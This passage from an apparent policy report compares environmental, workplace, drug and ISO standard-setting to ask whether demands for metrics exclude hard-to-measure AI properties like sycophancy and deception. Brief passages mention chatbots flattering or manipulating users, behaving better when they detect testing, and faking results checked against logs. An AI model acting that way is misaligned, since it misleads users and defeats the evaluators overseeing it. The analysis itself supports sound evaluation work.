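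A month later EPA applied the approach to mercury and other toxic metals from power plants. A 2024 rule had tightened those plants' limit on particles, which EPA uses as a proxy for metals such as arsenic, lead and chromium (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2026). EPA estimated at the time that the rule would cost $860 million and bring $300 million in health benefits and $130 million in climate benefits, according to Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards*. The agency adopted the rule even though the priced benefits were half the costs. EPA (2026) now points out, correctly, that the 2024 analysis put no dollar value on the reductions in the toxic metals themselves, so in 2024 an unpriced benefit could still help to justify a rule.

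EPA rescinded the 2024 changes to its Mercury and Air Toxics Standards (MATS) in February 2026. The National Law Review's *The EPA’s MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026) notes that EPA's analysis of the repeal reported savings of $69 million to $78 million a year but did not put a dollar value on any health benefits. Environmental groups and a coalition of states challenged the repeal in court that March, and by late June neither side had filed significant arguments on the merits. The judges may well ask why EPA did not value benefits it has the tools to estimate.

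An EPA spokesperson told reporters that "not monetizing does not equal not considering". This argument has some force where a statute makes health the criterion. Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation* notes that EPA must set national air-quality limits on health grounds alone and may not consider the cost of meeting them, so a missing dollar figure can't sway that decision. But where an agency does weigh costs against benefits, it can easily treat a benefit without a dollar value as zero.

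On September 14, 2026, the EPA repealed most of its 2024 greenhouse-gas standards for power plants, which it estimates will save up to $310 billion (EPA 2026). Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the health benefits lost through the repeal are worth more than twice the savings. Someone who rejects putting a dollar value on early deaths cannot make that comparison, whichever side they think it favours.

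EPA says it is deferring these benefits until the models improve, which in practice omits them from the cost-benefit totals. The case does not fit the claim well, because the metric existed and the agency withdrew it. EPA also changed its position on whether to count such benefits in 2020, in 2023 and 2024, and again in 2026. These shifts followed changes of administration and came much faster than changes in the science. The stated reason was that the benefits could not be measured well enough, but politics better explains the timing.

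### Benzene and the 428 exposure limits

The courts demanded numbers from workplace regulators. Benzene, a solvent and a component of petrol, causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most private American workplaces, cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, averaged over an eight-hour day. OSHA had little evidence about benzene's effects below 10 parts per million, but its policy was to assume that no level of a carcinogen was safe and to set the limit as low as industry could manage.

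In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's benzene limit 5–4. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that OSHA must first find that a workplace poses a "significant risk" that the new limit would reduce. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not count, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from breathing petrol vapour might. Stevens denied that this requirement was a "mathematical straitjacket" and allowed OSHA to err on the side of caution. Justice Marshall wrote in dissent that the ruling left workers to bear the risk whenever scientists couldn't yet quantify it.

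OSHA then estimated that 45 years of work at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with about 10 at 1 part per million. In 1987 it reissued the limit of 1 part per million, and this time it lasted. Nicholson and Landrigan (1989), in *Quantitative Assessment of Lives Lost Due to Delay in the Regulation of Occupational Exposure to Benzene*, calculated that exposures above that limit during the nine-year delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 leukaemia deaths.

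The claim holds up well for benzene. A demand for a number delayed the exposure limit, which returned once that number was available. Instruments could already measure benzene in air in 1978, but the harm at a given concentration was still missing. Tests for flattery have the same gap. A tester can report that a chatbot abandons correct answers in 5% of cases, but nobody has shown how many more people are harmed at 5% than at 1%.

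Producing such evidence for one substance is slow, so in 1989 OSHA issued limits for 428 substances in a single rule, taking many of the limits from professional bodies' existing lists. Industry groups thought some limits were too strict, and unions thought others were too lax. In *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992), a federal appeals court threw out all 428. The court accepted that OSHA could cover many substances in one rule, but it required the agency to show that existing exposure to each substance posed a significant risk and that each limit was feasible in every affected industry.

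The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to finish a standard. At that pace, 428 separate standards would take about 3,000 years one after another, or 30 years if OSHA could work on a hundred at a time. OSHA went back to its older limits, most of which date from around 1970, and it acknowledges that many of them are out of date. Some states that run their own programmes kept the 1989 limits, but at federal level nothing has reversed the ruling for most of these substances, and the deferral has lasted more than thirty years.

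Congress freed EPA from having to prove the risk of each toxic air pollutant before acting, and EPA then issued standards, but Congress never did the same for OSHA.

### Hazards with no limit value

OSHA can fall back on the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which contains no exposure limit but requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To enforce the clause, OSHA has to prove that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause serious harm, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it.

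OSHA has also applied the general duty clause to a hazard arising from behaviour. In February 2010 a killer whale at SeaWorld in Orlando killed a trainer during a performance. No regulation limits how aggressive a whale may be, and most performances had passed without incident. OSHA cited SeaWorld under the clause, and a federal appeals court upheld the citation in 2014. SeaWorld's incident reports and its special precautions for that whale showed that it knew of the danger, and keeping trainers behind barriers or at a distance was a feasible remedy. Judge Kavanaugh, in dissent, compared the shows to football and motor racing, in which people accept physical risk as part of the job, and doubted that a labour agency should decide when such a risk is too great. The dispute was therefore partly about who should judge the risk, which more data about whales would not have settled.

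The clause is weak because OSHA has to argue each case from the beginning, usually after somebody is hurt. In 2012, a roofer in Ohio collapsed on their first day of work and later died, and OSHA cited the employer for exposing workers to excessive heat. The commission that reviews OSHA's citations threw out the citation in 2019 because the agency hadn't proved that the conditions were hazardous. A heat limit would have made that much easier to prove. Moving a hazard to a general duty therefore keeps it within the law but makes enforcement weaker and later.

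### The ergonomics repeal

Some rules are missing for reasons other than a lack of metrics. In November 2000 OSHA issued an ergonomics standard to prevent back, shoulder and wrist injuries from heavy lifting and repetitive work. It was mainly a management rule, but it contained many metrics. Once a worker reported an injury, the employer had to screen the job against thresholds such as lifting more than 75 pounds at one time or using a keyboard and mouse steadily for more than four hours a day. OSHA estimated costs of $4.5 billion a year and benefits of $9.1 billion.

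OSHA's ergonomics rule took effect in January 2001. By the end of March, the Senate had voted 56–44 and the House 223–206 to overturn it, and President Bush had signed the resolution. This was the first successful use of the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets Congress cancel a new regulation by simple majority. (Senators who opposed the mercury repeal tried to use the same law in 2026, but the Senate declined to take up their resolution, according to the Congressional Research Service.) The Act also forbids an agency to reissue a cancelled rule in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law. OSHA then relocated ergonomics to voluntary guidelines and the general duty clause, where it remains at the federal level.

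Opponents did complain about measurement, calling the science unsettled and the rule vague, and business groups put the cost at many times OSHA's figure. But a National Academies panel had reported in January 2001 that the evidence linked these injuries to physical conditions at work. Congress barred a similar rule, so better evidence alone could not bring this one back. It did so without asking for better thresholds or waiting for the lawsuits already under way. California, with the same science available, has had its own rule on repetitive-motion injuries since 1997.

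After the benzene ruling, OSHA could still win by measuring more, but after the ergonomics vote it could not. A behavioural property may be dropped from an AI standard because evidence is lacking or for reasons that more evidence would not change. Asking whether anyone has said what evidence would restore the property can help distinguish the two.

### Work-related stress

Stress at work is more like a behavioural property of AI than any chemical is. Several regulators have addressed it even though it has no unit, it depends on the person and the situation, and people disagree about how much pressure is too much.

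British employers must by law assess risks to their workers' health, including stress. In 2004 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, published its Management Standards to help them do it. The Standards are guidance. They cover six aspects of work (demands, control, support, relationships, role and change) and describe a state to aim for in each. Under "demands", for example, the aim is that employees say they can cope with their jobs and that the employer has a system for responding when somebody can't.

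HSE supplies a metric, a 35-item questionnaire that lets an employer compare its average score in each area with those of other organisations. An early draft set pass marks that required 85% of staff to give a satisfactory answer in some areas and 65% in others. HSE dropped the pass marks after a pilot and kept the questionnaire as a way of finding problems. Drug regulators also rely on questionnaires to measure what only the patient can feel, but an employer with a poor score on HSE's questionnaire has not broken the law by scoring poorly, though one that never assessed the risk may have.

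ISO 45003 (2021) takes a similar approach for organisations anywhere. It advises employers to look for hazards in how they organise work, in relations between people and in the physical environment, then consult workers, act and review the results. It sets no exposure limit. It is guidance for use with ISO 45001, the certifiable standard for safety management, so an organisation can't fail ISO 45003 separately.

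Australia has made the duty binding. In 2022 it added psychosocial hazards to its model safety regulations, which each state and territory can adopt. Victoria was the last to introduce its own rules, in December 2025. The model rules define a psychosocial hazard as one that arises from the design or management of work, the workplace, its equipment or people's behaviour there, and that may cause psychological harm. Employers must eliminate the risk where reasonably practicable, and otherwise reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. When choosing how, they must consider how long, how often and how severely workers are exposed to the hazard, and how it combines with others. For instance, a call centre would have to consider abusive callers together with understaffing, since each makes the other worse.

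Courts can enforce duties of this kind. In 2023, before Victoria had specific rules, a court fined the body that administers the state's courts A$379,157 under the general safety law. Staff at the Coroners Court had worked for years with traumatic material, heavy workloads and alleged bullying, and one of them had died by suicide. The employer pleaded guilty to failing to assess the risks properly. The prosecution didn't need a threshold for stress because it could rely on evidence of what a competent employer would have looked into.

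It is much less clear whether any of this reduces stress. *HSE Management Standards and Stress-Related Work Outcomes* (Kerr, McHugh and McCrory, 2009) surveyed staff of a health and social care trust in Northern Ireland. Those who rated their working conditions better on HSE's questionnaire also reported more job satisfaction and less anxiety and depression. That suggests the questionnaire measures something relevant, though unhappy people may give more negative answers to every question. The study doesn't show that using the Standards makes anyone better off. HSE's surveys of working conditions from 2004 to 2010 found little overall change. In 2024/25 HSE estimated that 964,000 workers had stress, depression or anxiety caused or made worse by work, more than in most earlier years. Some of the rise may be because workers are more willing to report such problems, and nobody knows what the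 figure would have been without the Standards.

Part of the difficulty is that employers have few proven remedies for workplace stress. *Preventing Occupational Stress in Healthcare Workers* (Ruotsalainen et al., 2015) reviewed 58 studies. Relaxation and training in coping skills helped individuals somewhat, but the only organisational change that showed a benefit was better work schedules. A process rule can therefore require an employer to look for a solution even when no proven one exists.

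Regulators addressed workplace stress through process duties and guidance, with a questionnaire as a partial proxy, rather than waiting for an exposure limit. This counts against the simple claim that requiring measurable metrics pushes out properties that are hard to measure. It also fits Coglianese and Lazer's prediction that regulators turn to management rules when measurement is costly. A sceptic can fairly answer that including stress in the documents has had little visible effect on the workplace.

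### Where the parallel with AI breaks down

The approach that worked for toxic air pollutants might partly work for AI. A standard could require every developer to match the best 12% on a test for sycophancy, without deciding how much sycophancy is safe. Comparative methods such as Chang and colleagues', which rank models without a pass mark, would suit such a standard. But sycophancy tests differ in what they count, whereas solvent emissions can be measured in grams at every plant.

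Evidence of harm is also harder to obtain for AI. OSHA's benzene figures came from the medical histories of workers whose exposure went back decades. AI developers replace their models within months, and a model's successor may behave differently. There are no death records for a disaster that has never happened. An AI system may also respond to signs that somebody is testing it. In that respect it is more like SeaWorld's whale than like benzene, which evaporates the same way whether or not an inspector is present.

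The largest difference between workplace hazards and value alignment may be how much people agree on what counts as harm. Nobody disputes that leukaemia is harmful, and even the employers who fought the ergonomics rule didn't dispute that back injuries are. Stress is more contested, but regulators can ask workers, who know best whether they are coping. Asking users about flattery is less reliable because many of them like it, and people whom a chatbot has successfully manipulated are poorly placed to report it. For value alignment as a whole, a regulator would also have to decide whom to ask.

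In the workplace and environmental cases, the government could also act on hazards that the standards left out. Congress could overrule a criterion that excluded pollutants from regulation, and OSHA could use the general duty clause when it had no limit to enforce. A committee that writes a voluntary AI standard has neither power. If it leaves a property out, users have to rely on whatever consumer, product or safety law applies where they live.

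## Drug regulation

Unlike any standards committee, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medicine off the market until the manufacturer proves that it works, and since 1962 the law has required it to do so. Drug regulation still covers pain, fatigue and despair, which suggests that requiring measurement does not necessarily push out what is hard to measure.

### Proof of effect

Both houses of Congress passed the new law unanimously after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The drug was never approved for sale in the US, but American doctors had handed out samples, and the FDA links it to birth defects in 17 children there.

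Thalidomide was a safety failure, but the most far-reaching change that followed concerned effectiveness. Before 1962, a manufacturer had to show only that a drug was safe, and its application took effect automatically unless FDA objected. Under the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, FDA must refuse a drug if there is "a lack of substantial evidence" that it does what its manufacturer claims. Substantial evidence means "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. FDA then applied the same test to drugs already on sale and found that about 1,000 of some 3,400 products didn't work.

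Congress did not say which effects count. The manufacturer chooses what to claim and must provide evidence for that claim, so a headache pill must be shown to relieve headaches, even though no instrument can detect a headache. A benefit that nobody has measured may still be real, but the company can't put it on the label. To get the claim approved, the company can measure something easier than the benefit or find a way to measure the benefit itself.

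### Extra heartbeats as a proxy for survival

A surrogate endpoint, the medical version of substitution, is a measurement that stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as living longer. Using one saves a lot of time. For example, a trial can show within weeks that a drug lowers blood pressure, but it takes years to show that the drug prevents strokes.

After a heart attack, the heart's main pumping chambers often contract too early, producing extra beats. These can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that stops the heart from pumping. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, doctors therefore reasoned that a drug that suppressed the extra beats should prevent sudden death. Flecainide, which the FDA approved in 1985, and a similar drug, encainide, suppressed them very well. The paper cites the philosopher Bennett Holman, who argues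 that the manufacturers' financial interests helped this reasoning to spread.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested it. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Researchers first gave each patient a drug to see whether it suppressed the extra beats. Only patients for whom it worked went on to the main comparison, in which chance decided who stayed on the drug and who got a placebo. Everyone in the drug group had therefore already done well on the surrogate. The results after an average of ten months were as follows:

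| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from any cause | 63 | 26 |
| Share of patients who died | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| Deaths from abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |

The drugs caused about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, and the researchers stopped this part of the trial early. They continued with a third drug, moricizine, but according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, this trial also ended early because more patients were dying on the drug.

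The drugs did suppress extra beats, by blocking the channels that let sodium into heart cells. This also slows the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. In muscle scarred by a heart attack, a slowed signal can travel around the scar and return to tissue that has recovered and can fire again. The signal then keeps circulating, and the heart may go into fibrillation. Patients on the drugs had about as many rhythm disturbances and episodes of poor blood supply as patients on placebo, but more of them died of these events.

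Extra heartbeats predict death in people who take no drug, but a treatment can reduce this proxy without reducing the danger, or while increasing it. Similarly, a developer could lower a chatbot's rate of flipped answers by training it never to back down. The chatbot would then hold on to its wrong answers as firmly as its right ones, leaving users worse off even though its score improved.

Researchers discovered the mistake through another metric, the number of deaths, although the trial is often cited as a warning against metrics. Nobody has a measure of value alignment as simple as a death count. The nearest equivalent would be a trial that compares outcomes for people who use a chatbot with a good sycophancy score and people who use one with a bad score.

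### An accelerated approval that failed

The FDA still accepts surrogates. Since 1992 it has granted accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, provided the company runs a trial afterwards to confirm the benefit. This worked well for HIV, where the early drugs that improved blood measurements generally helped patients live longer.

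Approving a drug based on a lab measurement worked badly for obeticholic acid, sold as Ocaliva. FDA approved it in May 2016 for primary biliary cholangitis, a disease that slowly destroys the liver's small bile ducts. The evidence was that it lowered alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that rises in the blood when bile ducts are damaged. In the confirmatory trial of 334 patients, those on the drug did no better than those on placebo when researchers counted deaths, liver transplants and signs of liver failure. FDA reported in December 2024 that, among trial patients with earlier-stage disease, 7 of 81 on the drug had needed a transplant, compared with 1 of 68 on placebo. The manufacturer, Intercept, withdrew Ocaliva from the US market in September 2025 at FDA's request.

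Intercept objected that the trial was hard to interpret because many patients had dropped out or had started taking the drug on prescription. The objection is fair, but it also shows a problem with accepting the proxy, because once a drug is on sale, patients have little reason to stay in a trial where they may get a placebo. Undoing a decision based on a blood test took nine years, even though the regulator could order the follow-up trial.

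### How patients' reports became evidence

Pain has no blood test, and FDA has approved painkillers on patients' own ratings for decades. An article giving the agency's perspective, *Patient-reported outcomes to support medical product labeling claims* (2007), explains why it needs such ratings: only the patient knows some of the effects of a disease and its treatment. The difficulty was to decide which questionnaires to trust. FDA's *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* (2009) answered this with a procedure that has four main steps:

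1. **Define the concept.** The company states exactly what it wants to claim. One question may be enough for the intensity of pain, but physical function needs several. If a drug improves only one symptom out of six, the company may claim that symptom and not "symptoms" in general.
2. **Draft the questions with patients.** Researchers interview patients until further interviews bring up nothing new, then ask them to explain what they take each question to mean. FDA prefers to ask whether patients did something, such as climbing stairs, rather than whether they could, because people may say they can do things that they never do.
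3. **Test reliability and validity.** Patients whose condition is stable should get about the same score twice. The scores should also separate groups known to differ, agree with related measures as expected, and change when the patient's condition changes.
4. **Set a meaningful change.** The company decides before the trial how much an individual's score must improve to count as a benefit.

Suppose patients who call themselves "much better" have typically dropped 3 points on a 10-point fatigue scale. If a new drug lowers the average score by 1 point, every patient may have improved by 1 point without noticing, or a third may have improved by 3 points and the rest not at all. Counting the patients who improve by at least 3 points distinguishes these cases.

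The order of the steps matters because, as the FDA warns, good reliability can't make up for questions that miss what patients care about. Developers of AI tests have often skipped the equivalent of step 2, and many of the tests have weak construct validity.

A symptom can enter the evidence on drugs late, as fatigue did for myelofibrosis, a bone-marrow cancer. In 2011 FDA approved ruxolitinib for the disease. In one of the main trials, patients rated six symptoms in a daily diary, including night sweats, itching and pain under the ribs. The total score fell by at least half in 46% of those on the drug and 5% of those on placebo, and FDA let the company put this result on the label. The score left out fatigue, one of the most common complaints. A later version of the diary, which a consortium of drug companies helped develop, counts fatigue. It provided the main result for another drug, momelotinib,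 which FDA approved in 2023.

Daily functioning is harder to measure because it isn't a single sensation. The latest guidance, FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), divides it into hygiene, continence, dressing, feeding and mobility, and each of these into particular tasks. Patients and carers can first agree on which tasks belong on the list, which makes it possible to measure daily functioning as they have defined it. A company that gives the tasks equal weight when adding them up has to justify doing so.

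The 2025 guidance also covers reports by clinicians and observers, and tests of performance such as the distance a patient can walk in six minutes. It lists eight things a company may need to show, including that fatigue, faulty memory or a patient's expectations don't distort the scores too much. A companion document covers how large an effect must be to matter to patients. FDA issued that document as a draft in April 2023 and had not finalised it by April 2026.

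All of this is slow and expensive. FDA runs a voluntary programme that approves instruments in advance so that any company can use them, and its target times for the three stages of review total 19 months. Reasner, Sekar and Bent of FDA count 67 projects in the programme at the end of 2025 in *Update on FDA's COA Qualification Program* (2026). Over the previous seven years, FDA received 80 opening letters for new projects but only 11 full packages of evidence. Companies can also submit an instrument together with a drug, so these figures leave out much of the work.

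### Suicidal thinking

Suicidal thinking resembles the behavioural properties of AI more closely than pain does, because people may hide it and experts may disagree about what counts. In 1990 psychiatrists described six patients who had become intensely preoccupied with suicide after starting the antidepressant fluoxetine (Prozac). An FDA advisory committee found no credible evidence in 1991 that antidepressants caused such thinking.

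The concern returned in 2003, this time about children. Meyer et al. (2010) recount that the FDA noticed signs of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in trials of paroxetine, another antidepressant, and asked for data on eight other drugs. The data were inconsistent because nobody had designed the trials to look for suicidal thoughts. Doctors had written down whatever patients happened to mention, and each company had labelled it in its own way. One trial recorded apparently suicidal events as "emotional lability", while another counted a girl who had slapped herself in the face as a suicide attempt.

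FDA therefore asked researchers at Columbia University to classify the cases consistently, which they did from written accounts of each one, as the Institute of Medicine's *CNS Clinical Trials* (2010) describes. Nine outside experts sorted 427 events without knowing who had taken a drug and who a placebo. Three experts read each account, and all three agreed on 86% of them. To count as a suicide attempt, an act had to involve at least some intent to die. If the patient hadn't stated any, the experts could infer it from the circumstances, such as a jump from a tall building. They found 26 possibly suicidal cases that the companies had labelled as something else and rejected 12 that the companies had included. The number of patients classified as having attempted suicide fell from 78 to 34.

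The FDA's analysis of the reclassified events appeared in 2006. Young people on antidepressants were 1.95 times as likely as those on placebo to have suicidal thoughts or behaviour, according to MDedge's *Antidepressants Raise Suicide Risk, Data Show*. Scientific American reports the rates as 4% on the drugs and 2% on placebo. None of the patients died by suicide.

British regulators acted before the reclassification, advising doctors in December 2003 against treating depression in under-18s with most of these drugs. FDA reviewer Andrew Mosholder also concluded from the companies' own labels that the drugs raised the risk, but the agency wanted better data and did not announce its strongest type of warning until October 2004. The reclassification made the risk estimate lower and more precise but still showed an increase. So the demand for a good metric delayed the American warning by about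 ten months, and the FDA issued the warning before it had a tool for asking patients directly.

Reclassification couldn't recover thoughts that nobody had asked about. It also left a possible bias, because patients with side effects see their doctors more often and so have more chances to mention suicidal thoughts. To address this, the Columbia researchers developed an interview, the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, so that every patient could be asked the same questions at every visit. FDA issued draft guidance on such assessments in 2010. The revised draft, FDA's *Suicidal Ideation and Behavior* (2012), accepts the scale and defines 11 categories: five levels of suicidal thinking, five of suicidal behaviour, and self-injury without suicidal intent. The interview's opening questions take a minute or two if the answers are all no.

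The first draft guidance came seven years after the 2003 signal and twenty years after the first case reports. FDA still listed the 2012 version as a draft in July 2026. Sheehan, Giddens and Sheehan argue that flaws in the categories make data hard to compare between trial sites and over time. David Sheehan developed a competing scale, so he has relevant expertise but also a stake in the criticism.

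### Whether the same could happen for AI

Requiring metrics can evidently lead people to develop them. This happened in drug regulation because the FDA could refuse to approve a drug or allow a claim about it, and because someone paid to validate the metrics.

Regulators mostly lack the power to withhold approval of AI. In the US and the EU, a developer can release a general-purpose AI model without a regulator's approval. It can also call its chatbot honest without first showing anyone evidence, although consumer protection authorities may act later if the claim is misleading.

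AI companies have plenty of money for validation but less reason than drug companies to spend it. A drug company that validates a fatigue questionnaire may gain a claim that its competitors lack about a drug it can sell for a decade or more. An AI developer that validates a flattery test may only learn that its own chatbot fails. Large customers or insurers could change this by insisting on validated tests.

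Drug companies had a commercial reason to measure relief from pain and fatigue, because it helps sell drugs. They had no such reason to look for suicidal thoughts, and a metric for those came only after FDA commissioned the work. Deception and manipulation by AI systems are also harms that no seller wants to advertise, so the slower history of the suicidal thoughts metric is probably the better guide to how metrics for them will develop.

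Another difference is that a chatbot's reports about itself are harder to trust than a patient's. A patient's report of pain is evidence because the patient is the one who feels it. A chatbot's statement that it never flatters users is a product of training, and a developer can train a model to say this without changing how it treats anyone. Researchers are still working out when such statements reflect anything inside the model. Even if the chatbot gave the same answer a thousand times, that would show only reliability, which FDA wouldn't accept on its own from a questionnaire either.

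FDA's methods for patients who can't or won't report are a better model. Babies can't describe an itch, so FDA advises having a parent record how much the baby scratches, and discourages asking the parent to answer as if they were the child. People may conceal suicidal intent, so the Columbia interview also requires the interviewer to consider any available information from family, doctors and hospital records. A tester could treat an AI system's statements the same way. The tester can check an admission that the system faked a result against the log of what it did, and still has to read the log if the system denies faking anything.

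## ISO's drafting rules and its AI standards

An ISO or IEC committee can't put a requirement into a standard unless somebody can verify that a product or organisation meets it. But the committee can easily get around this rule by publishing the same idea as a recommendation or as background information. SC 42, the two organisations' joint committee on AI, has done this with much of its work on ethics.

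### What the drafting rules forbid

The ISO/IEC Directives are the shared rulebook of ISO and IEC. Part 1 covers procedure, and Part 2 covers how committees word their documents. The 2026 edition of Part 1 still refers drafters to the 2021 edition of Part 2.

The ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2 (2021) define a requirement as a statement of "objectively verifiable criteria" that users must fulfil to claim conformity. Drafters mark requirements with the word "shall" and may include only those that can be verified. They may not use subjective phrases such as "sufficiently strong", so a requirement that an AI system be "sufficiently honest" would also fail.

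ISO's general drafting rule is that requirements must be verifiable, but they don't have to be numerical, so the claim that the rule demands metrics overstates it. One example in the rules is a table that "shall have four wooden legs", which anyone can verify by looking. Under the rules, a requirement on the table's stability and strength is preferable, because a maker can then use three steel legs if they meet it.

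The claim is much closer to the truth for stability, reliability and lifetime. A committee cannot specify these for a product unless a known test method can verify them in a reasonably short time, and a manufacturer's guarantee is no substitute. A requirement that a chatbot stay honest for as long as people use it would in effect be a reliability requirement.

To be 95% confident that a chatbot deceives users in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, a tester needs about 30,000 independent test conversations with no deception. Software can run that many quickly, so time may not be the main obstacle to verifying such a limit. It is harder to make the test conversations resemble real ones and to make sure that the chatbot doesn't behave better because it has detected a test.

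For complex products, ISO and IEC suggest that a standard can require suppliers to publish performance data instead of meeting a limit, as long as it specifies how to measure performance. For example, it could require a developer to state how often its chatbot abandons correct answers, without setting a maximum. ISO and IEC don't accept this approach for health and safety requirements, so a committee that decided flattery was a safety matter would have to agree on a limit.

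Under the rules, committees should also leave out most requirements on how a manufacturer makes a product and rely on tests of the finished product. The rules allow exceptions where the manufacturing process must be inspected, as it must for pressure vessels. This default conflicts with Coglianese and Lazer's advice to regulate management when results are hard to measure. SC 42's AI standards, however, mostly set requirements for process, which the rules treat as an exception.

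Part 2 also limits committees to characteristics "suitable for international acceptance", so they could reject even a measurable limit on flattery because countries disagree about it. They may also offer several options where laws or social conditions differ, which lets them handle differences in values without leaving the subject out of the standard.

### Consensus and votes

A draft standard goes through negotiation in committee and then up to two ballots of the national standards bodies. In Part 1, ISO/IEC (2026) require the committee to try to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Opposition counts against consensus only if it is sustained, concerns substantial issues and comes from an "important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leaders decide whether opposition meets this test. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they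 can go ahead if they fail. Opponents may appeal but have no veto.

The ballots are stricter for documents that can bind users more tightly:

| Document | What it may contain | Vote needed to publish |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Requirements, recommendations, information | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against |
| Technical Specification | The same | Two-thirds of participating members' votes |
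| Technical Report | Information only | Simple majority |

In joint committees such as SC 42, each country has one vote, and abstentions don't count. If only participating members vote on an International Standard, the limit on negative votes is stricter than the two-thirds rule. If 30 votes are cast, 21 in favour and 9 against meets the two-thirds rule but exceeds the limit, because 9 is 30% of the total. The draft can pass with at most seven votes against.

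If each of the 30 members independently has a 10% chance of voting against a draft because of one contentious clause, the draft passes about 99% of the time, compared with 4% under unanimity. So if the need for consensus keeps a clause on human values out of an ISO standard, it probably does so before the ballot, when the drafters are deciding what to propose and concede. A chair may drop a clause to avoid an argument, even though it would have survived a vote.

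ISO counts a negative vote only if technical comments accompany it. A country that dislikes the values behind a clause therefore has to find a technical fault in it, such as a vague term or a missing test method. Its disagreement over values may then appear as an objection about measurement.

### Room for ethics outside the requirements

The verifiability rule applies only to requirements. Drafters mark recommendations with "should", and users can ignore them and still claim conformity. A committee could write that developers should respect human values, and no auditor would have to check whether they do. A Technical Report can't contain requirements or recommendations, so its drafters can discuss a subject freely.

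A committee may choose a Technical Specification when it can't get enough support for an International Standard, when it doubts that it has consensus, or when the subject is still under technical development. More research might fix the last problem, but it would not necessarily win over a country that objects to the content. The label "Technical Specification" therefore doesn't show whether a committee lacked a metric or an agreement.

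Deferral has also become riskier under Part 1. Committees can study a subject that isn't mature enough for a standard as a "preliminary work item". Under the rules that took effect on October 5, 2026, ISO and IEC automatically cancel such an item if it hasn't become a formal proposal within 24 months. The limit is meant to keep items from sitting for a long time without progress (ISO, 2026). But a property that needs five years of research before anybody can test it will drop off the programme unless somebody proposes it again.

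### What SC 42 has written

Ethics has been part of SC 42's job since its first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018, when it resolved to include societal concerns in its programme (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *JTC 1 SC 42 Business Plan 2024*, 2024). A narrow mandate therefore can't explain what its standards leave out.

ISO listed more than 90 SC 42 documents and projects in June 2026. No title mentions alignment, deception or manipulation, while three mention ethics and three mention bias. Titles are a crude guide, and ISO sells the full texts of most of these documents. The free previews usually cover the scope, the contents list and the opening pages, so they can show that a subject is present but can't prove that it is absent. The documents most relevant to the claim are these:

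| Document | Form | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 42001 (2023), AI management system | Requirements for organisations | Assessing a system's consequences for individuals, groups and societies |
| 23894 (2023), risk management | Guidance | Finding and treating risks to aims such as fairness, privacy and safety |
| 42005 (2025), impact assessment | Guidance | Carrying out and documenting an assessment |
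| 25059 (2023), quality model | Definitions of qualities | Includes "societal and ethical risk mitigation" |
| TR 24368 (2022), ethical concerns | Information | Principles and methods, without advocating any values |
| 22443 (draft), ethical considerations | Guidance | Identifying and addressing ethical issues |
| 25029 (draft), nudging | Guidelines and requirements | Designing responsible nudges |
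| 22989 (draft amendment), terminology | Explanation of a term | What "AI alignment" means |

ISO/IEC 42001 is the AI standard that companies can be certified against. Its requirements apply to the organisation, which largely sets its own goals for how its AI systems behave. For instance, a company must define a process for assessing how its systems could affect people, and must keep the results. An auditor can check both. A company whose chatbot flatters users could pass if it had assessed the flattery and decided on reasonable grounds that the risk was acceptable.

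ISO/IEC 42001 also contains a counterexample to the simple claim. A company must set objectives for its use of AI, but they must be measurable only "if practicable". ISO uses the same wording in its other management standards. A company could adopt the objective that its chatbot doesn't manipulate customers without scoring manipulation, although the auditor would still want to know how it monitors progress.

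The quality model in 25059 gives developers and customers a common vocabulary for the qualities they want. SC 42 included the mitigation of societal and ethical risk in the model in 2023, before it published its guidance on evaluating AI quality in 2024. It is now revising that guidance under a title that begins with "Measurement". The property entered a standard before the work on measuring it, which is the reverse of what the claim predicts. This was easier in a quality model, however, because naming a quality doesn't commit anyone to a minimum level of it.

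SC 42 has kept to information and guidance on ethics itself. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of ethical and societal concerns* (2022) is a Technical Report "not intended to advocate for any specific set of values". ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) helps organisations build impact assessment into their risk management. The draft Technical Specification 22443, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on addressing societal concerns and ethical considerations*, goes further by advising organisations on how to act on such concerns. A Technical Specification can contain requirements, but this draft's scope covers only guidance. ISO also chose guidance for work-related stress, in ISO 45003.

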